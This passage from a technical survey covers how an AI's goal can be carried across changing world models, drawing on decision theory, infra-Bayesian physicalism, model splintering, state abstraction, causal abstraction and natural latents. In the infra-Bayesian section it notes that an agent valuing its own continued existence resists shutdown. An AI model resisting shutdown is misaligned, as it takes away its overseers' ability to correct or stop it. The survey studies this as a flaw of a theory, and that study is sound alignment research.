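One consistent example is enough to refute a claim that a method always works. AIXI-atomic shows that a precise definition and unlimited computing power are not sufficient for a goal about the physical world, and the SmartVault shows that correct answers to easy questions don't guarantee correct answers to hard ones. Christiano and colleagues admit that no real AI will reason with one neat network of variables, but they argue that a method meant to work for every AI must also work for this simple one. They concentrate on worst cases because they fear a method that works on systems of human ability could fail with little warning soon after systems pass that level.

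The same examples give almost no information about how often a failure would happen. Christiano and his colleagues don't consider it very likely that an AI would think in vibrating strings while people think in particles, though the example is convenient. They worry more about models whose concepts are too messy to be called higher-level or lower-level than human ones. They were also unsure whether differences of ontology made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty in their problem. In 2024, a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expected noticeable overlap between an AI's ontology and the human one, at least where both are used to predict the natural world. Only studies of trained systems can show how much overlap there is.

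A thought experiment also cannot prove that a remedy works. If the breaker can't find a way for a method to fail, the method may be sound, or the breaker may have missed a flaw. Christiano and his colleagues would therefore treat a method that survived the game as ready for practical tests.

An idealised agent can also fail because of the idealisation. One way to check is to remove the unrealistic assumption and see whether the agent still fails. If AIXI-atomic could consider quantum physics and relearn what "carbon" referred to, it would have no reason to care about a universe outside the simulation. The strawberry agent could already revise its physics and concepts, but the labels still gave it a reason to press the button.

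## What decision theory allows a goal to be about

AIXI-atomic's programmers gave it a utility function that accepted only complete arrangements of classical atoms. Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices should fit together, and it ought to cover agents with any goal. But decision theorists disagree about whether a goal must be defined over complete descriptions of the world or can be about a statement as loose as "the room is warm".

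### Utility as a function of complete physical states

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski describes a view called *reductive utility*, which combines three assumptions:

1. The possibilities an agent has beliefs about are, roughly, complete physical configurations of the universe.
2. A rational agent's preferences amount to a utility function that gives each configuration a number.
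3. The utility function is computable, so some program can work out the utility of any configuration, to any desired accuracy, in a finite time.

Demski worried that this view might be a straw man, but at least one reader, Ben Pace, said in a review of the essay that he had held it before reading.

The view is attractive partly because a goal of this kind can concern things the agent never observes, so the agent gains nothing by holding a match to a thermometer to raise its reading. If everything else supervenes on the physical facts, a complete physical description also leaves out nothing the agent could care about. Requiring the function to be computable seems modest too, since the agent has to use it, and it is hard to see how a brain or a computer could use a function that no program can calculate.

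However, the utility function alone must then translate between levels. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the function must contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. Discovering something more basic than quarks would then cause an ontological crisis. In a review of Demski's essay, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy took this to be the first of the essay's two objections.

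Demski's other objection is that requiring computability excludes some simple goals. For example, an agent might get 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write the agent's history as a string of digits, with 1 for the day it presses the button and 0 for every other day. A program could scan the string and output 10 when it finds a 1, but if the agent never presses the button, the program will scan zeros forever without outputting −10.

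No other program would do better. To give an answer for the endless string of zeros, it would have to stop reading after some number of digits, say 1,000, and output roughly −10. It would then give the same answer for a history in which the agent first presses the button on day 1,001, where the correct answer is 10.

A supporter of reductive utility might be glad to exclude such goals. Kosoy finds them strange and points out that an agent with one may have no best plan. For example, suppose pressing the button on day *n* is worth 10 − 1/*n*. Each day is then better than the one before, but never pressing is the worst outcome. Another commenter proposed giving the utility function a single input, "pressed" or "not pressed", which makes it trivial to compute. Demski replied that the agent can't observe this input, because it only sees whether it has pressed the button so far. The proposal also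 abandons reductive utility, since "pressed" doesn't describe a complete physical state.

### Desirability at any level

In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that does not need complete states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, its distinctive feature is that propositions are the objects of both belief and desire. An agent gives a probability and a *desirability* to "the room is warm", to "molecule 1 is fast" and to "I will light the stove". The numbers have to obey an averaging rule. If A and B cannot both be true, then

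des(A or B) = [P(A)des(A) + P(B)des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose an agent thinks that if the room is warm tonight, there is a probability of 0.8 that the stove is heating it and 0.2 that the house is on fire. It gives "warm by stove" a desirability of 11 and "warm by house fire" a desirability of 6, so it likes warmth a lot and houses only a little. The desirability of "the room is warm" is

(0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 6) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 10

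If the agent then learns that the stove is unreliable, and comes to think the two explanations equally likely, the desirability of a warm room falls to 8.5. The agent still values each kind of warm room as it did before. But if a cold room has a desirability of 9, the agent used to hope that the room was warm and now hopes that it is cold.

The value of a high-level proposition depends on beliefs about how it comes true, unless every way it could come true is equally good. This matters when copying people's values into a machine. A designer might ask people how good a warm room is and build their answer, 10, into an agent as a constant. The people answered on the assumption that fires are rare, but the agent would also assign 10 to a room heated by a burning house, and could make such rooms common.

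The rule gives the same result however finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose it splits "warm by stove" into a case with the window shut (probability 0.6, desirability 12) and one with the window open (probability 0.2, desirability 8). These average to 11, as before, so the desirability of "the room is warm" is still 10. The agent can stop dividing at whatever level suits the decision. Bolker's mathematics assumes that it could always divide further, if only by adding how some coin would land, so an agent could approach a complete description of the world but never reach one.

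Demski values the Jeffrey-Bolker approach because it favors no level of description. Reductive utility starts from the universe and derives the value of everything else from it, whereas Jeffrey and Bolker start from what the agent can think about. Tables and quarks then have the same status, because the agent infers both from experience. Demski found it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

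The theory also lets the agent decide whether to press the button without evaluating an endless string, at least in simple cases. Suppose pressing is worth 10 and never pressing is worth −10, and the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to never pressing, 1/4 to pressing on day 1, 1/8 to pressing on day 2, and so on. Its expected value is then (½ × 10) + (½ × −10) = 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and its expected value falls to about −3.3. After two days, its expected value is −6. Pressing at once is worth 10, so the agent presses.

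Kosoy replied with a case in which the difficulty returns. Someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. Anyone can calculate the probability of a press by any given day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program eventually halts. Mathematicians have proved that no program can calculate that number, so the desirability of the agent's prospects is uncomputable too.

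Demski's preferred answer is *logical induction*, in which an agent keeps revising its probabilities for statements it can't yet prove, in a way that no simple betting strategy can exploit indefinitely. The agent no longer has to calculate the exact number, but it can go on believing that it will press the button some day and never press it. Demski considers this a problem for AI alignment because people watching such an agent would want it to press the button.

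### Why preferences may not reveal the goal

Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences among propositions meet certain conditions, some combination of probabilities and desirabilities will represent them. But there may be many such combinations. Suppose the agent's desirabilities average zero over all possibilities and never fall as low as −2. One can then replace its probabilities and desirabilities with

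P′(X) = P(X) × [1 + des(X)/2]

des′(X) = des(X) / [1 + des(X)/2]

and every preference stays the same. Someone who thinks that a warm night and a cold night are equally likely, and values them at 1 and −1, can therefore have exactly the same preferences as someone who thinks a warm night three times as likely, and values the two at ⅔ and −2.

This is awkward for an AI that has to learn a person's goal from their choices. The value the person assigns to "the room is warm" depends on both their tastes and their beliefs about fires, and even a complete record of their preferences might not separate the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this is one reason economists, who usually prefer to infer beliefs and desires from choices, have largely ignored the theory. The philosopher James Joyce doesn't consider this a defect, and points out that knowing which things a person thinks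 more likely can restore a unique answer. An AI could get some of that information by asking the person.

### Small worlds

Economists more often use the theory in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage separates *states*, which the agent can't control, from *outcomes*, which it cares about, and treats an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. Choosing a level of description then means choosing how much detail to include in an outcome. "I drink lemonade this weekend" has too little detail, because lemonade is better on a hot day. The outcome has to mention the weather. If it also matters whether a friend who loves lemonade is there, the outcome has to mention that too. Strictly, an outcome must include everything that could affect its value to the agent.

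Savage knew that nobody makes decisions this way. *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (Modica, 1991) quotes his description of the ideal, in which "a person has only one decision to make in his whole life", namely how to live. Real people use *small worlds*, which ignore most distinctions. A cook deciding whether to crack a sixth egg into a bowl of five good ones considers only whether the egg is rotten. *The Foundations of Statistics* uses two proverbs to describe the contrast: in a small world one can always look before one leaps, but in a large world some bridges can't be crossed until one comes to them. *Making decisions in large worlds* repeats both proverbs.

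The problem is to say when a decision that looks right in a small world is also right in a larger one. Suppose a small world has two outcomes, "warm" (worth 10) and "cold" (worth 9). Lighting the stove and leaving a burning curtain alone both lead to "warm", so the agent is indifferent between them. Once it distinguishes the two kinds of warmth, lighting the stove is worth 11 and leaving the curtain alone is worth 6. The value of 10 was a correct average over the ways the room might become warm, but it is wrong for both acts. Jeffrey's formula avoids this error by using the probabilities given each act, provided that the agent has thought of fires.

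Decisions made in separate small worlds can also interfere with each other. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) shows that Savage's axioms don't guarantee that maximizing expected utility within a small world is best, unless the gambles in different small worlds are independent. For example, buying shares in one's employer may look sensible to someone thinking only about investments, but the shares are likely to crash when the employer cuts jobs.

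Adding detail to the outcomes causes a problem in Savage's theory, because his proof requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. These include an act that produces "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay comparing Savage's theory with Jeffrey's, gives the example of an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains. Jeffrey's theory lets an agent leave out anything it considers impossible.

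Savage tried to define a satisfactory small world by reference to the complete one, but was unhappy with the result because checking it meant "taking the grand world much too seriously". Later writers have mostly given up that approach. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, treats a small world as something people construct, and an expected-utility calculation as an argument by analogy with a gambler in a game of chance, which may or may not be convincing. Modica instead considers an agent that suspects its small world leaves things out. The agent values an act that seems to guarantee a good outcome slightly less than the outcome itself, and one that seems to guarantee a bad outcome slightly more, so both values move towards some middle value. With a middle value of 5 and 80% trust in its model, an act that seems certain to produce an outcome worth 10 would be worth 5 + 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 9.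 This discount might make an agent more cautious about unfamiliar ways of getting "warmth", but only if it trusts its model less when the means are unfamiliar.

### Learning to split a possibility

When an agent thinks of house fires for the first time, it has to change its list of possibilities. Philosophers and economists call this *awareness growth* and have tried to find rules for it over the last 15 years or so. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, illustrates the two main kinds with a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner's list is incomplete if it leaves out tsunamis, and too coarse if it includes them but doesn't distinguish the directions they might come from. Splitting "tsunami" into four directions is a *refinement*.

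Most of this work concerns probabilities. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities, a principle called *reverse Bayesianism*. In an example from *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, someone thinks there is a 4/5 chance that Jan is on the political left and a 1/5 chance that Jan is on the right, and then learns to divide each side into libertarians and authoritarians. Under the principle, left stays four times as likely as right, but the principle doesn't determine how to divide the 4/5 between left-libertarian and left-authoritarian.

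Even this modest principle is doubtful. An agent that knew only about stoves might think a warm room and a cold room equally likely. Realizing that fires also heat rooms may reasonably make warmth seem more likely. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson examined the principle in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), and Stefánsson reported in the summary of a talk at Stockholm University that it does not hold in general, though a more restricted version does. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies to similar counterexamples by separating two steps, in which the agent first revises its list of possibilities and then assigns probabilities to them. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that ordinary Bayesian theory does not need amending, because awareness growth is just an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart.

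Dietrich's rules also cover utilities. When awareness changes, the outcomes that survive keep their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Utilities of 0, 5 and 10 could become 1, 2 and 3, but not 1, 2 and 9. If "warm" splits into "warm by stove" and "warm by fire", the old outcome does not survive, and the rules don't determine the value of either new one, including how bad "warm by fire" is.

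Jeffrey's averaging rule is only a weak constraint when the new possibility is rare. Suppose the agent that valued diamonds and then discovered carbon-14 thinks there is one chance in a million that a given diamond consists of carbon-14, and insists that "diamond" keep an average value of 1. It can still value a carbon-14 diamond at 0, 1 or 1.17, because keeping the average at 1 changes the value of an ordinary diamond by at most about a millionth. Yet the choice could determine what the agent does with a whole planet once it can make carbon-14 in bulk.

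London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, ask whether an agent should look for such distinctions before acting. They use the Jeffrey–Bolker theory and assume that the value an agent now gives an act equals the average value it expects to give that act after further thought. Suppose an agent values "heat the room" at 10 and expects to find two equally likely ways of doing it, one worth 12 and the other 8, but doesn't yet know which is which. The average is still 10, but once the agent can tell the two apart, it can choose the better one and gain 2. London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain is always positive if thinking takes no effort and the agent thinks the two versions might differ in value. If thinking does take effort, and each further distinction is worth less than the last, the agent should stop when the next one is worth less than the effort of finding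 it.

In the main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. While they think only of "shares of the orange", whatever one gains the other loses. Then they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. If neither cares about the other part, each can get all of what they wanted instead of half.

The result supports giving agents finer descriptions than the ones in which people first state their goals, but only if the agent can choose between the new versions. Learning to distinguish two kinds of bad weather brings no such gain to someone who can't control the weather. The result also covers only distinctions within a possibility the agent already had. London and Mohseni describe their subject as specifying more precisely the commitments an agent already endorses. If an agent's goal was about ghosts and its new model contains none, the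 result doesn't apply, because the new model has no ghost possibility to divide more finely.

### Kosoy's case against the Jeffrey–Bolker solution

Kosoy agreed with Demski that changing ontologies are a real problem, but found the case for the Jeffrey–Bolker theory weak. A full solution would have to explain what language the propositions are in and how their desirabilities change with experience, and then prove that agents built this way do well. This criticism seems right. The theory allows a goal to be about warmth, and it shows how the value of warmth should fit with the values of stoves and fires. It doesn't explain how an agent recognizes warmth after replacing its model of the world, because it assumes the agent knows what its propositions mean.

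Kosoy also argued that the theory is unnecessary. A utility function can take a high-level description as its input, and microscopic physics can enter only as a more detailed account of how the high-level things behave. Demski replied that people may have no single high-level description to use as the input. For example, an economist describes people as satisfying individual preferences, while a hippie describes them as having good or bad energy, and someone who sees merit in both may never finish the philosophical work of reconciling them. Kosoy saw no reason why mathematics should reconcile the two descriptions, and thought it better to treat human preferences as changing over time and have an AI learn how they change. Demski later conceded that the essay had shown only that a plausibly more useful alternative to reductive utility exists, and had not made much of a case against utility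 functions in general.

### Utility that depends on computations

The rival that Kosoy recommended in the review comes from *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a paper by Kosoy and Appel. The paper proposes that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out, whatever those processes consist of. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant computation is a simulation of the physics its designers used to define "diamond". The agent can change its theory of physics completely and still ask whether the universe is running that computation.

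Kosoy and Appel reject the alternative of giving each theory of physics a dictionary that translates it into the terms of the goal, because a theory that already contains a word for paperclips can easily include absurd laws about them. An agent might then have to take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of nature doubles if all the paperclips are red.

The *bridge transform* is a mathematical operation for deciding which computations a universe runs. In the simplest case there is one program, which outputs either 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which. Suppose that a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if the output were 0, and with probability 0.3 if it were 1. The two predictions overlap by 0.3 (lamp on in either case) plus 0.1 (lamp off in either case), or 0.4. This overlap is the part of the lamp's behaviour that doesn't depend on the program, so the probability that the universe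 is not running the program is at most 0.4. If the output made no difference to anything physical, nothing would show that the program was running.

The method needs an agent whose uncertainty about the outputs of programs can't be expressed as a single probability. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst one in the set. Such a set can also represent an incomplete theory of physics. If an incomplete theory is enough to define a goal, the designers of a diamond-making agent would not need a complete one, though the parts they had would still need to be correct. A reader of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* asked what evidence there was that rough models of physics can be turned into goals in this way.

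The theory has an odd consequence, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*. Roughly, the more computations the universe runs, the better. Under the theory, closer inspection can always reveal a computation that a coarser description missed, so an agent can establish that the universe is running a computation but never that it isn't. Suppose the agent thinks it bad for the universe to run a certain computation, such as a mind in agony. It can't rule out that the computation is already running at a level it hasn't examined, and it has to prepare for the worst. It therefore counts the harm as present whatever it does, and has no reason to prevent it.

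Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. The agent may prefer green to red, but having both experiences must be at least as good as having only one. Having either one must also be at least as good as having neither, so the agent cannot prefer seeing nothing to seeing a red room.

For a selfish agent of this kind, death is the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get the agent to shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world can't be bad, even if everyone in it is miserable. Most people would disagree. The theory can't represent the preferences of someone who would rather have no world than a world of unrelieved torture, so it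 can't translate that person's goals from one ontology to another.

Kosoy and Appel list several possible replies. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, which would explain why their preferences break the rule. The mathematics may be wrong, although the simplest repair stops the theory from working properly when an agent moves to a more detailed description. An agent may never be certain that death is the end, in which case what looks like a preference for non-existence could be hope of an afterlife. Or people could accept the principle. In a review a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting something strange, but the theory remained Kosoy's best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of.

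## Theorems on carrying a goal from one level to another

Kosoy and Appel wanted a method that would work for any theory of physics. Most other mathematical work on moving goals between levels is narrower in scope. It starts with two specified models of the same thing, or with one model and a proposed simplification, and derives what happens to a goal defined in the original model.

### A corridor with an extra place

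*A sketch of a value learning sovereign* used a function φ to translate an AI's model into a person's, but did not explain how to find it. De Blanc had already proposed a way to find such a function in 2011. The proposal treats a world model as a machine with a finite number of hidden states. On each tick, the agent acts, the machine moves to its next state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The function φ maps each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old model, and the state's utility is the expected utility under that distribution.

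To choose φ, a computer also searches for a second function from the old states back to the new ones, and adjusts the two functions together until each machine matches the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into an old one, works out the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should match the new machine's direct prediction. The two machines should also predict the same observations. de Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and infinite when the translation gives zero probability to something that is possible in the original machine.

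In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation that de Blanc's program found was, to within rounding:

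| New place | Old place | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The goal stays at the right-hand end because of what the agent sees there. If φ sent place 4 to the old right end, then under the translation an agent at place 4 would see the right end. The new model gives that observation probability zero, so the mismatch would be infinite. Sending place 5 anywhere but the old right end would also make the mismatch infinite, because no other old place gives the agent the same observation.

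de Blanc allows that, with some stretching, the agent might stand at place 4 instead, because the corridor is longer than expected. In the old corridor, the right end was also three steps from the left end. If the programmer chose it because a lamp hangs three steps in, place 4 is the right answer and the method gets it wrong. Neither machine contains the lamp, so no comparison between them could reveal the mistake.

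The corridor is a very small test, and de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. The method covers only finite machines, and the agent has to keep the same sensors and possible actions. Ten searches from random starting points ended at several different answers, and the table shows the best one. The method is infeasible for large models because the table for φ becomes too large. A room with 20 molecules, each fast or slow, has about a million states, and a room with 21 has about two million, so φ would need 2⁴¹ entries, or about 2.2 trillion.

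One later critic doubted that an agent would need to search for φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually shows how that theory relates to the old one. Relativity, for example, includes a rule for adding velocities that nearly matches the old rule at low speeds. The critic's larger complaint was about goals that can be met to different degrees. Suppose an agent wants to be as far along a line as possible and believes the line has ten positions, worth 0 to 9. It then learns that there are 100. If φ rounds each new position down to an old one, positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4 and position 50 is worth 5. The agent would see no point in walking from 40 to 49 but would give up a lot to take the next step.

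A φ that uses probabilities can soften these jumps. An agent that valued the four places of the old corridor at 1, 2, 3 and 4 would value the five new ones at about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. These steps are still uneven. Most people would probably prefer 1, 1.75, 2.5, 3.25 and 4, but the programmer would have to supply this preference for even steps, which is a further preference about what utility functions should look like.

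### Model splintering

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that an agent should watch for cases in which a goal has several good translations. Armstrong describes a model by the features it uses, the environments it covers and the probabilities that connect the features. A new model refines an old one if it covers the same environments at least as well and distinguishes at least as much. A new reward function is acceptable only if it agrees with the old one wherever the old model applied. The goal *splinters* if two simple, natural reward functions both meet this condition but disagree about some new environment.

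Armstrong's example, borrowed from Yudkowsky, is a factory that handles two kinds of object. "Rubes" are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and "bleggs" are furry blue eggs that glow. A robot earns one point for each rube. It could count red things, smooth things, cubes or dark things and get the same total. Then a furry red cube arrives that doesn't glow. It is worth 1 by colour, 0 by texture, and ¾ if all four features count equally.

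Stranger rules also fit the factory's records. Suppose the robot adds 1 point for a cube, ½ for smoothness and ½ for darkness, then subtracts 1 for redness. Every rube still scores 1 and every blegg 0, but a smooth, dark, blue cube would score 2.

Adding a fifth molecule to the four-molecule room caused the same problem, because "at least three fast" and "at least three quarters fast" had always agreed and now could disagree. Armstrong proposes that when an agent's goal splinters like this, the agent should treat the disagreement as a signal to ask someone or act cautiously. AIXI would get no such signal, because it handles a scientific revolution like any other data, by changing the weights of its programs.

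The agent also needs to remember its original training and check each new model against it, not only against the most recent version of its goal. Suppose the robot learns in the factory to describe objects only by colour, then moves to a wider world, and later learns about shapes. At each step the natural continuation is to count red things, so the robot notices no splintering. But if it compares its latest model with its factory training, it finds that counting cubes would have fitted that training equally well.

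The weak point is the requirement that reward functions be simple and natural. Without it, every goal would always splinter, because anyone can invent a rule that counts all red objects except one particular cube. Armstrong leaves open how to measure simplicity and how much disagreement to tolerate. An agent with the wrong measure could constantly interrupt its owners or miss the case they cared about.

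### When merging states loses nothing

An agent that simplifies its model faces the opposite risk, because it may throw away something its goal depends on. Research on automated planning provides an exact test for this. Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig set it out in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2003), using the idea of *bisimulation* from computer science. An agent can merge states into groups without loss if, for every action, any two states in the same group

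- give the same reward, and
- have the same total probability of leading to each group.

The best plan for the groups is then also the best plan for the original states. De Blanc matched two models using a form of bisimulation that ignored rewards.

Take the four-molecule room in which molecule 1 sits by a cold window and turns slow at the next tick. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every tick on which the room is warm, and for now it can only wait. The groups "warm" and "cold" fail the test, because some warm arrangements lead to warmth and others to cold. Three groups pass:

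| Group | Number of arrangements | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules 2, 3 and 4 all fast | 2 | Warm now and later |
| Molecule 1 and exactly two others fast | 3 | Warm now, cold later |
| All others | 11 | Cold now and later |

If the agent earns points when molecule 1 is fast, it needs a different grouping, with eight arrangements in "molecule 1 fast" and eight in "molecule 1 slow". Neither grouping works for the other goal. For example, the arrangements that stay warm include one in which molecule 1 is fast and one in which it is slow. An agent that might have to serve either goal would need five groups.

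The groups the agent needs also depend on its abilities. Suppose it gets a heater that can speed up molecule 2. The heater can make exactly one of the 11 cold arrangements warm, the one in which only molecules 3 and 4 are fast. The agent now has to distinguish that arrangement from the other ten. It also has to distinguish the one cooling arrangement that the heater can rescue from the other two, so it again needs five groups.

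A designer therefore can't choose the best level of description before choosing the goal, unless the model keeps enough detail for every goal under consideration. A good choice can also stop being good when the agent gets a new tool, because details the model leaves out can start to matter. When the heater arrives, the goal of a warm room is still clear, but the agent can't pursue it well with a model that groups all 11 cold arrangements together as "cold".

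Looser tests allow more states to be merged. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman, 2006) compares five tests, including one that merges states whenever the same action is best in all of them. An agent that already knows the best actions can still choose them using these groups, but one that learns from the groups may settle on a worse plan.

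Even the strict test is impractical without some tolerance, because a difference of one in a billion between two probabilities would prevent their states from being merged. If merged states have the right probabilities but their rewards differ by up to ε, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of γ per tick, its estimate of a plan's total value can be wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the error is at most 1 point out of a possible 100.

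### Total cholesterol

Bisimulation can't be applied until someone has chosen a goal. *Causal abstraction* asks instead whether a simplified model gives correct answers about what would happen if someone intervened, and so turns Yablo's idea of proportionality into a test that a whole model can pass or fail. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave a precise version in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). It uses a function τ, which summarizes a detailed state in high-level terms, and a function ω, which does the same for interventions. For every intervention *i* that the model has to cover, two routes must give the same probabilities:

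τ(result of *i* in the detailed model) = result of ω(*i*) in the high-level model

Total cholesterol is a standard example of a variable that fails. It is mostly the sum of the cholesterol in two kinds of particle in the blood, LDL and HDL. LDL contributes to heart disease, while people with more HDL tend to have less heart disease, and doctors long took HDL to be protective. To put invented numbers on this older view, let a person's risk of heart disease over ten years, in per cent, be

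10 + 0.1 × (LDL − 120) − 0.2 × (HDL − 50)

Someone with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 50 has a total cholesterol of 170 and a risk of 10%. If their total rises to 180, the risk becomes 11% if the increase was in LDL, or 8% if it was in HDL. The high-level model has only one intervention, "raise total cholesterol to 180", so no single prediction can be right for both cases.

Later evidence has cast doubt on HDL's protective effect. In a trial reported in 2012, the drug dalcetrapib raised patients' HDL by about a third without preventing heart attacks. But "raise total cholesterol" remains ambiguous even if HDL has no effect on risk, because the risk after raising HDL is then 10%, which still differs from 11%.

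The high-level model still works if it only has to cover a limited set of interventions. Suppose the only available method is a diet that adds three units of LDL for every unit of HDL. Raising the total by 10 then always adds 7.5 to LDL and 2.5 to HDL, so the risk becomes 10.25%. The model stops working once someone invents a drug that changes HDL alone, just as a new ability made the description inadequate in the heater example.

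Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern argued in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019) that the 2017 definition was too permissive, because models whose causal workings have little in common can satisfy it if ω and the probabilities are chosen conveniently. Their stricter versions make the translation of interventions follow from τ. In one of these, constructive abstraction, each high-level variable also summarizes its own separate set of detailed variables. Total cholesterol fails these versions too. Temperature in a sealed container of gas comes much closer to meeting them, because heating the gas to 23 °C produces the same pressure, once the gas has settled, whichever molecules received the energy.

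A variable that fails as a causal abstraction can still define a clear goal. A laboratory can measure total cholesterol, so an agent told to lower it will know when it has succeeded. But the effect on the patient's heart depends on which kind of cholesterol the agent lowers, and an agent that lowered only HDL would have followed the instruction exactly. Designers can use causal abstraction to detect that a target has no definite connection to its purpose, but only if they have specified that purpose.

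### Natural latents and guaranteed translation

All these tests require both levels of description to be given in advance. John Wentworth and David Lorell ask which concepts an agent could be sure of translating into a model it has never seen. In *Natural Latents*, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers.

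Her latent must meet the two conditions that define a natural latent. *Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known, and *redundancy* means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine the latent.

Suppose a room has a left half and a right half, and a number from 1 to 6 describes the detailed state of each. Both numbers are between 1 and 3 in a cold room and between 4 and 6 in a warm room. Otherwise, they are random and unrelated. "Warm or cold" satisfies redundancy, because a 5 on the left is enough to show that the room is warm. It also satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows that the room is warm learns nothing about the right half from seeing a 5 on the left.

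The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Bob's latent be any mediator, and suppose it leaves a 50% chance that the room is warm and a 50% chance that it is cold. Since the halves are independent given Bob's latent, there would be a 25% chance that the left half was warm and the right half cold. But one half is never warm while the other is cold, so this chance must be zero. Bob's latent must therefore determine whether the room is warm or cold.

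So if Alice's latent meets both conditions, she has her guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other mediator can give it. Suppose Alice's latent records both the warmth of the room and whether the left-hand number is even. It still mediates, but Bob could use the exact state of the right half as his latent, which also mediates but doesn't determine whether the left-hand number is even. Alice's latent has to be recoverable from each half because Bob might use either one as his latent.

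The result can be applied directly to goals. If Alice's utility depends only on a natural latent, some function *f* recovers that latent from Bob's, and

Bob's version of the utility = U_Alice(*f*(Bob's latent))

gives every situation the same value as before. An agent that replaces its own model is in Bob's position, with its former self as Alice. However, the theorem shows only that *f* exists. Someone still has to work out which part of Bob's model to apply it to.

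In Wentworth and Lorell's example from physics, the temperature of a settled gas comes close to meeting both conditions. Samples from anywhere in the container give almost the same estimate of the temperature, and collisions quickly destroy any other connection between samples that are far enough apart. If the container is a room and someone lights a stove in one corner, temperature no longer qualifies, because a sample taken near the stove would give a misleading estimate for the far side.

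### How much approximation the theorems allow

Outside artificial examples, concepts meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree, and knowing one batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other. The theorem guarantees that someone who knew the coin's exact bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

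A looser definition of a natural latent allows it to contain random noise of its own. Such latents are easier to look for in data, but they are useful for translation mainly if a noise-free latent exists too. Wentworth and Lorell's first attempt to prove that a noisy latent implies a noise-free one, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step. In August 2026 Lorell published a computer-checked proof for two observables, in which the total error of the noise-free latent is at most 1,771 times that of the noisy one. Other researchers soon reduced the factor to 96.

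With the original factor, a total error of 0.001 bits in the noisy latent could become 1.77 bits, which is more than the maximum uncertainty about a yes-or-no concept such as "warm" (1 bit). With the later factor, it could become at most 0.096 bits. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is around 2.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is harder to relax. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an essay by the same researchers, describes a communication channel that takes in and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is random noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. By the usual measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which is very little for a system of this size. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit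 message, and Bob's is empty.

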